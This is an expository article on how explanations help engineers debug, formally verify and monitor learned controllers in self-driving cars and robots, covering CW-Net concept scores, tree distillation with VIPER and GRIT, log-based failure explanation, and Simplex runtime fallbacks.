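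Removing the cone ruled out the driver's theory, and the researchers could have done that without any explanation. The display gave them a better theory to test next. Without it, they might have gone on to remove a sign, repaint a line or wait for different light. CW-Net also allows a more direct test than rearranging the street. An engineer can set the "approaching stopped vehicle" score to zero and see whether the planner still stops the car.

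The cyclist case is more worrying because the car seemed to behave well. It stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver took this to mean that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the "close to cyclist" score stayed low, and the driver became more cautious after noticing this. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car.

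Published accounts differ over what was wrong. MIT News writes that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist properly. According to The Rundown's newsletter report *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to take cyclists as an input, which would reconcile the two accounts.

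This is the best example so far of an explanation exposing a fault in a car that was passing its test. A tester who scored only whether the car stopped would have marked every run as a success, because the backup system compensated for the fault in the planner. The fault could then have gone unnoticed until the backup braked too late.

However, engineers had simpler ways to find the fault. A log of which component applied the brakes would have shown that the emergency system intervened each time. They could also have found it by comparing the planned trajectory with the path the car took, or by checking the planner's list of inputs. The concept display had the advantage of informing the driver immediately, before anyone had reason to open a log. That is useful in road testing, but it does not show that a competent engineering team would have missed the fault without CW-Net.

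The preprint also describes a case involving parked cars, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers used a variant of CW-Net that computed the concept scores in parallel with the planner and did not feed them into its choice. The display was therefore a post-hoc explanation.

In these case studies, no second team tried to diagnose the same faults without the display, so nobody knows how many hours it saved, if any. The accounts also omit how often the scores misled the engineers.

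### What the studies of people measured

Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the explanations change what people believe about the car. In the preprint's online study, 120 people rated how much they agreed with a mistaken belief about why the car acted as it did. Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them.

A simple interpretation of this large difference is that the explanation contradicted the mistaken belief, and people who read the explanation believed it. They would probably have believed a wrong explanation just as readily, so the result matters for debugging only alongside evidence that the explanation was right.

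The studies in *Nature* use a better measure, which is whether people can predict what the car will do next. One online study compared nine Motional experts with 30 non-experts, and another analysed 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks, according to The Rundown. In the second study, people predicted the car's behaviour better with concept explanations than with information about speed and steering, including during surprising events. A persuasive but false explanation would not have produced this result, because the predictions were judged against what the car actually did.

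Sources differ on where the testing took place. MIT News reports that the road tests were on a private track and that the online studies used situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. Tomov says that the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around the city. The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car during the public-road recordings for the 99-person study. If so, participants in that study saw the planner's interpretation of real traffic, but the planner was not controlling the car.

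None of the studies had engineers find and repair a fault. According to the researchers' project page, as reported by The Rundown, CW-Net is a proof of concept that they tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, which an engineer reviewing a recording has.

### When a label drives the car but is wrong about the road

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful, but a faithful explanation can still be wrong about the road. In the cone case, "approaching stopped vehicle" accurately described the basis for the planner's decision even though the car was not approaching one, and this mismatch pointed to the fault.

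Such mismatches are common. According to the preprint, 23% of the concepts the classifier reported were present (its precision), and it reported 77% of the concepts that were present (its recall).

A classifier with a precision of 23% can still be right about most scenes if the concept it detects is rare. If the concept is present in 200 of 10,000 scenes, a classifier with a recall of 77% finds it in 154 of them. At 23% precision, those 154 are among about 670 reports, so about 516 reports are false alarms. That is more than three-quarters of the reports, but only about 5% of the 9,800 scenes without the concept.

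An engineer who investigates every report will therefore spend most of the time on false alarms, each with at least two possible causes. The planner may actually be responding as it would to a stopped vehicle, in which case there is a driving fault to repair. Or the score may have risen because of something else, such as a shadow or a road layout that often accompanied stopped vehicles in the training data, in which case the name on the dashboard is misleading. Both cases look the same on the dashboard, so the engineer has to experiment to tell them apart, for instance by putting a real stopped vehicle in the scene and checking whether the planner's response stays the same.

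Low scores are ambiguous as well. A low "close to cyclist" score correctly indicated that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, but a classifier that misses 23% of the concepts present will sometimes give a low score even when the planner's internal numbers represent the cyclist. The safety driver's suspicion was reasonable because the car met the cyclist repeatedly, and a single low score would have been much weaker evidence.

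### How information leaks through a concept layer

Concept scores can also carry information that their names do not describe. Suppose an invented planner computes its reward for driving on as

r = −4s − 80b

where s is the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and b is the score for "close to cyclist". In some scene s rises from 0.1 to 0.9, while b rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The display shows a stopped vehicle and no cyclist, so the engineer concludes that the car braked for the vehicle. But the change in s lowered the reward by 3.2, and the tiny change in b lowered it by 4. Most of the effect came through a concept that the display marked as absent. There may have been no cyclist at all, because training could have turned small changes in b into a private signal for something else, such as a wet road.

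A driving network can use small differences in its label scores that don't change the labels themselves. Researchers call this leakage, and the usual training method does little to prevent it. Training rewards the network for getting the labels right and for driving like the original planner. Scores of 0.01 and 0.06 both count as "no cyclist", so the network can use the difference between them for driving.

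Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured leakage in CW-Net's architecture. Their group includes Julie Shah, the other senior researcher on CW-Net. They trained the architecture on two simulated tasks. In the first, one aircraft follows another through manoeuvres, and exactly two of four concepts (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive) apply at any time. The second is a simple racing game in which exactly one of three concepts (left, right and straight) applies.

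One test for leakage compares pairs of similar cases that differ in one concept, such as lead pursuit in a climb and lead pursuit in a dive. It replaces the concept scores from the first case with those from the second, one group at a time, and records how far each replacement moves the controls. It then averages these movements over every order of replacement, as in a Shapley value. The final measure is each concept's share of the movement when a different concept changes. Concepts that are absent should contribute almost nothing.

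| Model | Share carried by present concepts, aircraft | Share carried by present concepts, racing | Error in imitating the original driver, racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect spread evenly over all concepts | 50% | 33.3% | – |
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| CCW-Net without causal training | 88.1% | 87.5% | 0.0419 |
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% | 0.0419 |

CW-Net did no better than an even spread, although it predicted the concepts with 91.2% accuracy for lead or lag pursuit, 98.2% for climb or dive, and 90.0% in the racing game. An engineer who checked only whether the labels were right would not have known that absent concepts accounted for half or more of the measured effect.

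This is consistent with the claim that every influence on the trajectory passes through the concept layer, because the scores did determine the action in these simulations. But many of the scores that mattered belonged to concepts that a reader would take to be absent. An engineer needs to know whether the car braked because it was approaching a stopped vehicle, and that explanation can be false even when the scores caused the braking.

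CCW-Net, the alternative that Rountree and colleagues propose, represents each concept as a vector (a short list of numbers) whose length shows whether the concept is present. Training pushes the vectors of absent concepts towards zero length, at which they contribute nothing to the output. This design accounts for most of the improvement. Additional training then penalises the network when changing an absent concept changes the output, when the present concepts alone fail to reproduce the expert's action, and when the separate effects of the concepts do not add up to the total.

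The improvement came with a loss of accuracy in the racing game, where CCW-Net's error in imitating the original driver was about 28 times CW-Net's. Both completed the track when the researchers watched them drive, so the difference may not matter in the game, but it could matter in a planner that has to leave exactly the right gap beside a cyclist. In left and right turns, the concepts that were present also accounted for only about 75% of the effect, well below the average for the game.

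When the researchers made 10% of the aircraft concept labels wrong, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, but concept accuracy hardly changed. Nobody can check 130 million driving scenes by hand, so a road planner is likely to train on some wrong labels.

The test on CW-Net used small networks with three or four concepts, not Motional's planner, where leakage could be lower or higher. The measurement needs only a trained model and recorded cases, so Motional could apply it to the car. Until someone does, the dashboard scores are best treated as leads for engineers to test. The engineers did this in the cone and cyclist cases, and their conclusions do not depend on the scores alone.

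### People often miss faults despite explanations

Controlled trials of other explanation methods have been much less encouraging than CW-Net's road cases. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately put faults into image classifiers. They trained some to rely on the background, trained others on wrong labels, and scrambled the weights of others. Heatmaps could expose reliance on the background but did not reliably expose wrong training labels.

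The researchers then asked people to act as quality testers for a company that wanted to sell a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, the classifier's answers and heatmaps, and judged whether the product was ready. They mostly failed to identify the faulty models from the heatmaps and relied on whether the answers were right. This is a serious problem for debugging because the heatmaps were supposed to expose models that give right answers for the wrong reasons.

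In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted artefacts such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background in medical images and dog photographs, and trained classifiers to depend on them. They then tried to detect this dependence using heatmaps, scores for the importance of human concepts, and lists of the most influential training examples. These explanations could help a tester confirm a suspected artefact, but they were ineffective when the tester did not know what to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as blur. Some heatmaps also suggested that a classifier relied on an artefact when it did not.

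Later studies with different designs gave mixed results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) had people study a classifier's explanations and then predict its answers on new images. Heatmaps helped when a classifier separated huskies from wolves by their background, but they did not help people understand the failures of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. The husky case resembles the dashboard light. In both, the false cause is visible and obviously irrelevant.

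In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of abstract animals and controlled which features a classifier depended on, so they knew which features participants should identify. People who looked at example images, arranged by the classifier's output, identified the relevant features better than people who received concept-based explanations. Software had extracted those concepts from the network, and they had no names, unlike CW-Net's. Even so, road studies should also compare explanations with sorted examples. An engineer with a good collection of recorded stops, sorted by how hard the car braked, might find many faults without any explanation method.

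These trials mostly used still images and heatmaps, and their participants examined classifiers they had not built. A safety driver with a live display in a familiar car is in a better position to find faults. The driver in the cone case also had a particular surprise to investigate, which is closer to confirming a suspicion than to searching for an unknown fault.

The cyclist case is a partial exception, because the car's behaviour wasn't surprising and the low score raised the suspicion. But this worked because somebody had already put "close to cyclist" on the list of concepts. CW-Net can't show a fault that its concepts don't cover. If a planner depended on glare or a vehicle's colour, the effect would show up under another concept or not at all. Choosing the concepts therefore has the same weakness as the hazard analysis at the start of a safety process, since both cover only the dangers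 that people thought of.

### Asking a robot program why

Engineers can find faults more easily in robots that use hand-written code to choose goals and actions. *Debugging Agent Programs with Why? Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) presents a debugging method for programs that consist of beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan states which goal it serves, the conditions under which it applies, and the steps to take. While the program runs, the software records which beliefs the program held and which plans it chose.

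Suppose a warehouse robot unexpectedly turns around in an aisle. A programmer asks why, and the software works backwards through the record. The robot turned because that was the next step in its plan for reaching the charger. It adopted that plan because it had the goal of recharging and believed the aisle was clear. It had that goal because it believed its battery was below 20%. If the battery was actually full, the programmer knows to examine the battery sensor rather than the route planner. The software answers "Why not?" questions similarly, by finding the condition that prevented an expected action.

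Such answers are faithful as long as the record is complete, because the software reads them from the steps that produced the action. There is also good evidence that the general approach saves time, a benefit that most researchers working on explainable robots assume without measuring. Winikoff adapted the approach from the Whyline, a tool for ordinary programs by Ko and Myers. *Designing the Whyline* (2004) reports that, in a small user study, the tool cut debugging time by a factor of nearly eight and programmers completed 40% more tasks.

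A trace of the program's decisions can explain the robot's behaviour only as far back as the first learned component. It may show that the robot believed the aisle was clear, but if a neural network produced that belief, the engineer still has to find out why. For a robot that combines written plans with learned perception, the trace at least shows which of the two to investigate.

### Failure summaries from robot logs

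Many robots combine modules from different suppliers, and each module writes its own log. An engineer may have to read thousands of lines to find out why a robot failed to bring a cup. REFLECT, by Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), uses a large language model to find the cause. It summarizes events from the robot's plan, its sound recordings, and a scene graph, which lists the objects in view and how they relate (for example, that the cup is inside the sink).

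As *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes it, REFLECT then goes through the plan and checks whether each subgoal succeeded. If a subgoal failed, the language model looks for an error in execution, such as a dropped cup. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for an error in the plan, such as a missing step. Liu and colleagues measured whether the explanation was correct, whether it gave the right time for the failure, and whether the robot could complete the task with a new plan based on it. The last test is unusually practical, because a plausible but wrong explanation will rarely lead to a plan that works.

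Love and colleagues argue that one language model should not have to explain every part of a robot. Their architecture, HEXAR, gives each module its own explainer and adds a selector that decides which one should answer. They installed it on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot, which did household tasks such as carrying objects between rooms and passing on messages. Its five explainers use different methods:

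| Robot module | How HEXAR explains it |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the instruction, the plan, any errors and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads filtered logs, with examples of known failures |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds what would have had to be different for the request to succeed |
| Speech | A fixed message reports that an utterance took too long |
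| Pizza recommender | LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most |

(The pizza recommender is a decision tree, so HEXAR uses a post-hoc method to approximate a model that a person could simply read. The researchers wanted to show that the architecture accepts any kind of explainer.)

When someone asks a question, the selector first checks whether the latest plan was invalid or any step in it failed. If so, it calls the explainer for the part that failed. Otherwise, a language model picks an explainer based on the wording of the question. The selector is useful because people ask about behaviour, such as why the robot did not go to the kitchen, usually without knowing which module was responsible.

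Love and colleagues compared HEXAR with two alternatives over 180 combinations of scenario and question. One alternative used a single language model for the whole robot, and the other used all the component explainers together. All three systems used the same language model, which was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The researchers counted an explanation as accurate only if it contained the true root cause and nothing false, so a long answer that listed every possible cause would fail. HEXAR was significantly better than both alternatives at finding the root cause and leaving out false information, and it was faster.

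Both checks have known answers, an advantage over studies that ask people how satisfying an explanation is. However, the robot had only five modules, and the navigation explainer came with an exhaustive list of examples, including the failures detectable from the logs. The experiment shows that HEXAR can recognise expected failures on one robot. New kinds of failure, where engineers need the most help, would be a harder test.

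The selector also depends on the robot to register its own failures. If the gripper reports success after picking up the wrong bottle, the status record shows no failed step, and the selector must choose an explainer from the wording of the question alone. Similarly, a detector that misses a person leaves no error message in the log. Love and colleagues acknowledge that the information the robot makes available may limit the quality of the explanations, and they recommend continuous logging of key events in sensing, decision-making and movement. For safety work, those logs need to include evidence from outside the suspected module, such as a second sensor or a video that a person can check.

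## How explanations help verify a learned controller

Verification determines whether a given failure could happen, whereas debugging deals with failures that have happened or that somebody suspects. To verify a learned controller, researchers often rewrite its decision steps in a form that both a person and a program can follow, usually a decision tree.

### A property, a model, and a proof or a counterexample

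A formal check needs a property (a precise statement of what must always hold) and a model (a mathematical description of the controller and sometimes of the world around it). A program called a solver then searches the model for a counterexample, a state where the property fails. If the solver proves that there is none, the property holds for every state in the model, including states that no test visited.

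Suppose a decision tree controls a car's brakes. When a person is within 20 metres, the car brakes if it is moving faster than 5 metres per second and coasts if it is slower. Otherwise it drives on. The property to verify is that the car brakes whenever a person is within 10 metres. For each path through the tree that does not end in braking, a solver searches for values that satisfy the path's conditions and put a person within 10 metres. The coasting path allows a distance of 8 metres and a speed of 4 metres per second, so the property fails, and an engineer can see which rule to change.

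The same search is much harder in a neural network than in a tree, where 385 leaves mean only 385 paths. In a common network design, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 units can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method is fast in the worst case.

The solver also needs a property written in terms of the controller's inputs, so it cannot check "stop for pedestrians" on a network that takes camera images. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by experts from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists specifiability, explainability and verifiability as separate challenges. The property is easy to write for a decision tree that takes distances and speeds, but the proof then assumes that perception supplies the right values. A proof that the car brakes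 for everyone within 10 metres does not cover a person the detector missed.

### VIPER: imitate the network, then check the tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an influential method of this kind, called VIPER. It starts from a network that already performs a task well and trains a tree to imitate it:

1. The network performs the task, and the software records each state and the action the network chose.
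2. The software draws a training sample from this record, in which states where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
3. A standard algorithm trains a tree to predict the action from the state.
4. The tree takes control. In every state it reaches, the software records what the network would have done and adds this to the record.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the researchers keep the tree that performs best.

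The tree has to take control because its mistakes lead to states the network would never have reached, and it must learn how to recover from them. The weight of a state s in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first takes action a and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst possible action. Suppose a car's expected reward is 100 if it brakes for a woman on a crossing and 0 if it drives on. On an empty road, the best action yields 100 and the worst 98. The weights are 100 and 2, so the crossing appears in the sample 50 times as often as an equally common stretch of empty road.

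Weighting made the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the older method it builds on needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues then checked several trees, all of which had perfect scores in ordinary testing:

| Task | Tree | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | A small change in the state does not change the action | Size of the tolerated change computed at five states, in under 3 seconds each |
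| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | Counterexample found; proved after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten time steps | Proved in 1.5 seconds, using simplified physics |
| The same, with the cart held near one spot | 3 nodes | The system settles back to upright | Proved for small disturbances in 3.9 seconds |

The simplified Pong result shows best what a proof can add to testing. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it, although the tree had played perfectly until then. The researchers found that either adding a rule at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem and made a proof possible.

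For the robustness check on Atari Pong, they also tried Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, on a network trained for the comparison. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though it computed a less precise answer. That comparison is eight years old. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, a 2025 paper, used a newer solver to check networks directly and found that checking time fell exponentially as the networks became simpler. But its test questions were random, and it describes designing questions that cover all risks as an open problem.

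*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees grow so large that people cannot work through them, even though a rule for each action always exists. In verification, the solver benefits from the tree's explicit structure whether or not anyone can read all of it, but people need readable inputs to write the property and a readable path to understand why it failed.

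### Checking predictions about other drivers

A self-driving car must predict what other drivers will do, such as whether a car approaching a junction will turn across its path. In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) used recorded traffic from three junctions and a roundabout to train decision trees that infer drivers' goals. The trees learned directly from the recordings rather than from a neural network, so they are interpretable by design.

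GRIT lists the exits a vehicle could take and uses a tree to compute a likelihood for each one. The tree starts from 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight at every step. At one T-junction, being in the correct lane to go straight on has a weight of 1.97, and being angled more than 0.05 radians to the left has a weight of 0.30. The likelihood of going straight on is then about 0.29, and those two factors are the explanation. GRIT then computes a probability for each exit by combining its likelihood with how often drivers took that exit in the training data.

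A neural network with memory, known as an LSTM, was the most accurate method overall. GRIT was about as accurate at two junctions and slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout. The LSTM was also faster, though GRIT was fast enough for real-time use. Brewitt and colleagues could check GRIT's trees with a solver, at an average of 65 milliseconds per property and tree:

| Property | Result |
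|---|---|
| A vehicle in the left-turn lane is most likely to turn left (T-junction) | Proved |
| A vehicle in the straight-on lane is most likely to go straight on (T-junction) | Counterexample |
| A vehicle in the straight-on lane has a probability above 20% of going straight on (T-junction) | Proved |
| The prediction never becomes less certain as a vehicle gets closer to its goal (T-junction) | Counterexample |
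| Being in the correct lane never makes a goal less likely | Proved for 43 of 47 trees |
| If a vehicle has stopped and oncoming traffic blocks its way to a goal, that goal is at least as likely as it would be without the traffic | Proved for 44 of 47 trees |

These proofs rule out some nonsensical predictions but do not show that the predictions are right. The 20% guarantee still allows the model to assign a probability of almost 80% to a turn when the other driver is going straight. None of the properties concerns collisions, because proving anything about collisions would also require a model of how the car's planner uses the predictions.

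A successor, OGRIT, handles vehicles hidden behind buildings or other traffic. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) reports that OGRIT was more accurate than GRIT in every scenario tested but took 26 milliseconds per inference, compared with GRIT's 4.9. The LSTM was still the most accurate. The solver proved two of three properties, including that blocking the view of oncoming traffic does not increase the model's certainty.

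### When the tree and the network disagree

If a company verifies a decision tree but deploys the neural network that the tree imitates, the proof covers the network only where the two agree. Suppose they agree on 99% of 100,000 test states and disagree on the other 1,000. If a pedestrian is stepping into the road in 500 of the 100,000 states, the tree could brake in all 500 and the network in none, which would account for only half of the disagreements. A solver could then correctly prove that the tree always brakes for pedestrians, even though the deployed car does not.

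VIPER's weighting makes this less likely. With the weights of 100 and 2 from the crossing example, the 500 hazardous states would make up about 20% of the tree's training sample, so a tree that got them all wrong would do badly in training. But the weights come from the network's estimates of future reward. If the network has wrongly learned that driving past a pedestrian carries no penalty, those states get a low weight, and training does little to make the tree match the network there.

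Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which an imitator's agreement with the expert is a very poor guide to its performance. One imitator copies the expert in every state but one and gets no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and gets nearly the full reward. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that good performance alone does not show that an imitator matches the original, so researchers have to measure agreement separately.

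The counterexample in simplified Pong is a real case of this gap. The original network did not make that mistake, so the imitation had introduced the fault that the solver found. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to carry results from trees over to networks. Their networks controlled simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets on a 20-by-20 grid. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of states, and a model checker put the probability of a collision among five drones at 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%. They give a worst-case bound for the network:

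p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H · ε

H is the number of time steps in an episode, here 200, and ε is the rate of disagreement, here 0.021. The bound is therefore 0.003 + 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. The bound would be under 1% only if the tree and network disagreed on fewer than 0.0035% of states, or 7 in 200,000. Farooq and Iqbal measured agreement on 20,000 states, too few to establish a rate that low even if they had found no disagreement.

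They therefore ran the original networks in simulation and found collisions in 0.2% of episodes. This is useful evidence that the networks rarely cause collisions under those conditions, but it does not depend on the tree. They also report that only 7% of disagreements between the tree and the networks occurred when drones were close to colliding. Such states may be rare, however, so the rate of disagreement within them could still be high. If they made up 1% of all states, the tree and network would disagree in about 15% of them.

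The result for the trees is not a strict guarantee either, because the model relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points for seven drones, so their claim that the total would still be well below 1% cannot be right.

### Deploying the tree, bounding the gap or choosing tests

Engineers can respond to the gap in three ways.

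| Remedy | What the proof covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the tree | The controller that drives the robot | The tree may perform worse than the network, and perception remains unchecked |
| Bound the disagreement | The network, if the bound is tight enough | A loose bound proves nothing |
| Use the tree to choose tests | Only the tree; engineers try its counterexamples on the network | Tests miss faults that only the network has |

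A tight bound is hard to compute because the solver has to analyze the network itself, which the tree was meant to avoid. Some models can be copied exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that turns a collection of many trees into a single tree that behaves identically, though finding that tree is also hard in the worst case. This would help an engineer whose planner is already a collection of trees, but it would not work for a deep network.

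Using the tree to choose tests takes little effort and gives no false assurance about the network. If the simplified Pong counterexample had been a driving scenario, running the network on it once would have shown that the network handled it. But finding no counterexamples in the tree would not justify running fewer tests on the network.

Only deploying the tree removes the gap, so the value of doing so depends on how much performance the robot loses. In most of Bastani and colleagues' tasks, it lost none. On a harder task, a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree scored about 4% lower than the network and needed 9,757 nodes. They reported no proof about that tree. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a tree of limited depth matched its teacher's 100% success rate on a control task. It also measures how abruptly the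 tree switches between actions, which success rates do not show. The paper only suggests using such a tree to plan a car's path, with a network for perception.

Trees can also fail because they are simple. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) found a small tree attractive for controlling a power grid, but the tree allowed a sharp overload in one scenario, possibly because its rules were too coarse to respond to small changes in the grid. The paper calls the tree a candidate controller, "not a safety-certified system". A tree controlling a robot arm or car could have the same problem if it treats gaps of 1.1 and 1.9 metres alike.

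Making a tree small enough to read may change its behaviour again. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, prune a tree one step at a time, rerun it after each cut, and keep the cut only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not become unacceptably worse. This protects the average score, but a cut could remove a branch that matters in a rare emergency, so engineers would also have to repeat the formal check.

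The controller in the car can differ from the one that was verified even when nobody uses a decision tree, because companies often shrink a driving network to fit the car's onboard computer. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) tested a network in a driving simulator as they compressed it. The network first lost driving ability when they removed whole groups of its units, and they warn that overall scores may not reveal such losses. So a proof or test result for the original network may not hold for the compressed version in the car.

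### Turning a counterexample into an explanation

A solver returns a counterexample as a list of values that an engineer has to interpret. In the GRIT case, the vehicle was in the straight-on lane, 78 metres from its goal, with a speed of 0, an acceleration of −1 and a slight angle to the left. The tree gave it a 20% chance of going straight on. Brewitt and colleagues explain that a slow, decelerating vehicle angled to the left may well be about to turn left, so the prediction was reasonable and their property was too strict.

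OGRIT produced a similar case. The researchers expected that a car stopped at a junction would be more likely to be turning right if oncoming traffic was hidden than if the road was visibly clear. In the counterexample, another car had stopped 8.5 metres ahead, which was a good reason to stop even on a clear road. The explanation showed that the property being checked had left out the vehicle in front.

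An engineer therefore has to decide whether the fault lies in the controller, the property or the model of the world. The GRIT values suggest a problem with the model as well. A stationary car with negative acceleration would be starting to reverse, but the researchers' explanation describes a car that is slowing down. A solver will use any combination of values its model allows, so the engineer should check that a counterexample could occur on a road before repairing anything.

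People who inspect a model's failures may also explain real faults away. Brewitt and colleagues inspected the four trees that failed the lane property and judged all of their predictions reasonable. They may be right, but they had built the model and knew what it had predicted before they looked for a reason. A fairer check would be to show the same scenes to people who had not seen the predictions and ask them where the vehicle was going.

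Language models can write the explanation. *ExVerus* (2026), which concerns proofs about ordinary software, prompts a model to describe a failed proof in plain English and list values that would violate the property. An engineer can run the program on those values to see whether the failure occurs, but the description may still give the wrong cause.

A tree can also help locate a fault in time. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) describes trees that output several future actions at once, so engineers can check a short plan before the robot carries it out. In one simulated task, a tree predicted crashes about seven time steps ahead, and its planned actions helped identify the node responsible.

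### Verifiable agents for hazardous sites

Robots that inspect nuclear stores can use hand-written rules for their high-level decisions, which avoids the need to imitate a network. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a "Central Executive" with two parts. One is an agent program of beliefs, goals and plans, like the programs Winikoff debugs with "Why?" questions. The other is an explainer that stores what the agent believed, which plan it chose and why. Machine learning handles narrower tasks such as recognising objects. Every part of the robot must send its information to the Central Executive, because the explainer can't explain what a component does on its own.

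The AJPF tool can check agents written in the language Gwendolen by examining every way the program could run. It checks the agent's actual code, so engineers don't have to show that a surrogate matches the original. The properties it checks concern what the agent believes and does, for example that it will eventually believe it has reached its destination. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this property and still stop in the wrong place, so engineers have to test the sensors separately.

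Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate the explanations with a wheeled rover that measures radiation among drums of nuclear waste. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, it could show an image of the obstacle its sensors reported, so the operator can check whether the obstacle was really there.

An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and reports which rule prevents it. This tests only one instruction in one situation, while the formal check covers the whole program. But an inspector who can't read temporal logic (the notation for the formal properties) can use the answer to find out whether the program enforces the rule the site needs. If the engineers had proved that the rover stays one metre from the drums but the site requires two,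 the inspector's question could expose the mistake even though the proof was correct.

Luckcuck and colleagues propose the architecture but leave building it to future work. The trial instructions would also require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. Engineers would have to verify the modified agent, because otherwise its answers to the inspector could differ from what the rover does in the store.

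## How explanations are used to monitor a robot in operation

A proof covers only the situations in its model, so a verified robot can still meet something that nobody modelled. A runtime monitor watches the robot while it works and can respond to faults that inspection, testing and proof missed. The response usually comes from another program, which has a second or two to act.

### From a signal to a stop

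Many times a second, a monitor reads a signal, such as the distance to the nearest object, turns it into a score and compares the score with a threshold. A score above the threshold raises an alarm, which triggers a fallback. The robot may slow down, ask a person to take over, or make a minimal-risk stop, coming to rest in the safest place it can reach.

Engineers rarely have enough examples of failure to set the threshold from them. They usually record scores during normal operation and set the threshold so that only a small share of them, such as 5%, exceed it. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. A single odd image can raise the score, so some monitors average scores over about a second or wait for two high scores in a row, which delays the alarm.

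### The Simplex arrangement

Something has to drive the robot after an alarm. Engineers devised the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks.

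The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. Suppose a car's safe controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, the car needs 13.4² / (2 × 6), or about 15 metres, to stop, so the monitor must switch before the gap to an obstacle shrinks to that distance. If engineers can guarantee only half that braking because the road might be wet, the limit becomes 30 metres, and the monitor interrupts the learned planner more often, even on dry roads.

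Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, describe this limitation in general terms. The learned controller can act freely only within the region where engineers can certify the safe controller. For mobile robots, they propose computing that region during operation, for the current conditions, and choosing among several safe controllers.

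The safe controller doesn't need to match the learned one's abilities, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, and may only be able to stop the robot. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a switch back to the learned controller once the robot is safe and stable. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between controllers can make a robot unstable. One precaution is to use different limits for the two switches, so that the safe controller takes over at 15 metres, for instance, and hands back control at 25.

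Nesti and colleagues tested a neural network backed by a monitor and a safe controller on a motor-driven pendulum and a small rover with a camera and lidar. For the pendulum, they calculated the states from which the safe controller could recover. The rover's dangers were too varied for this calculation, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The network ran under Linux, while the monitor and safe controller ran in a protected partition of the same chip, so they could also take over if the network's output came too late. The researchers report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the network.

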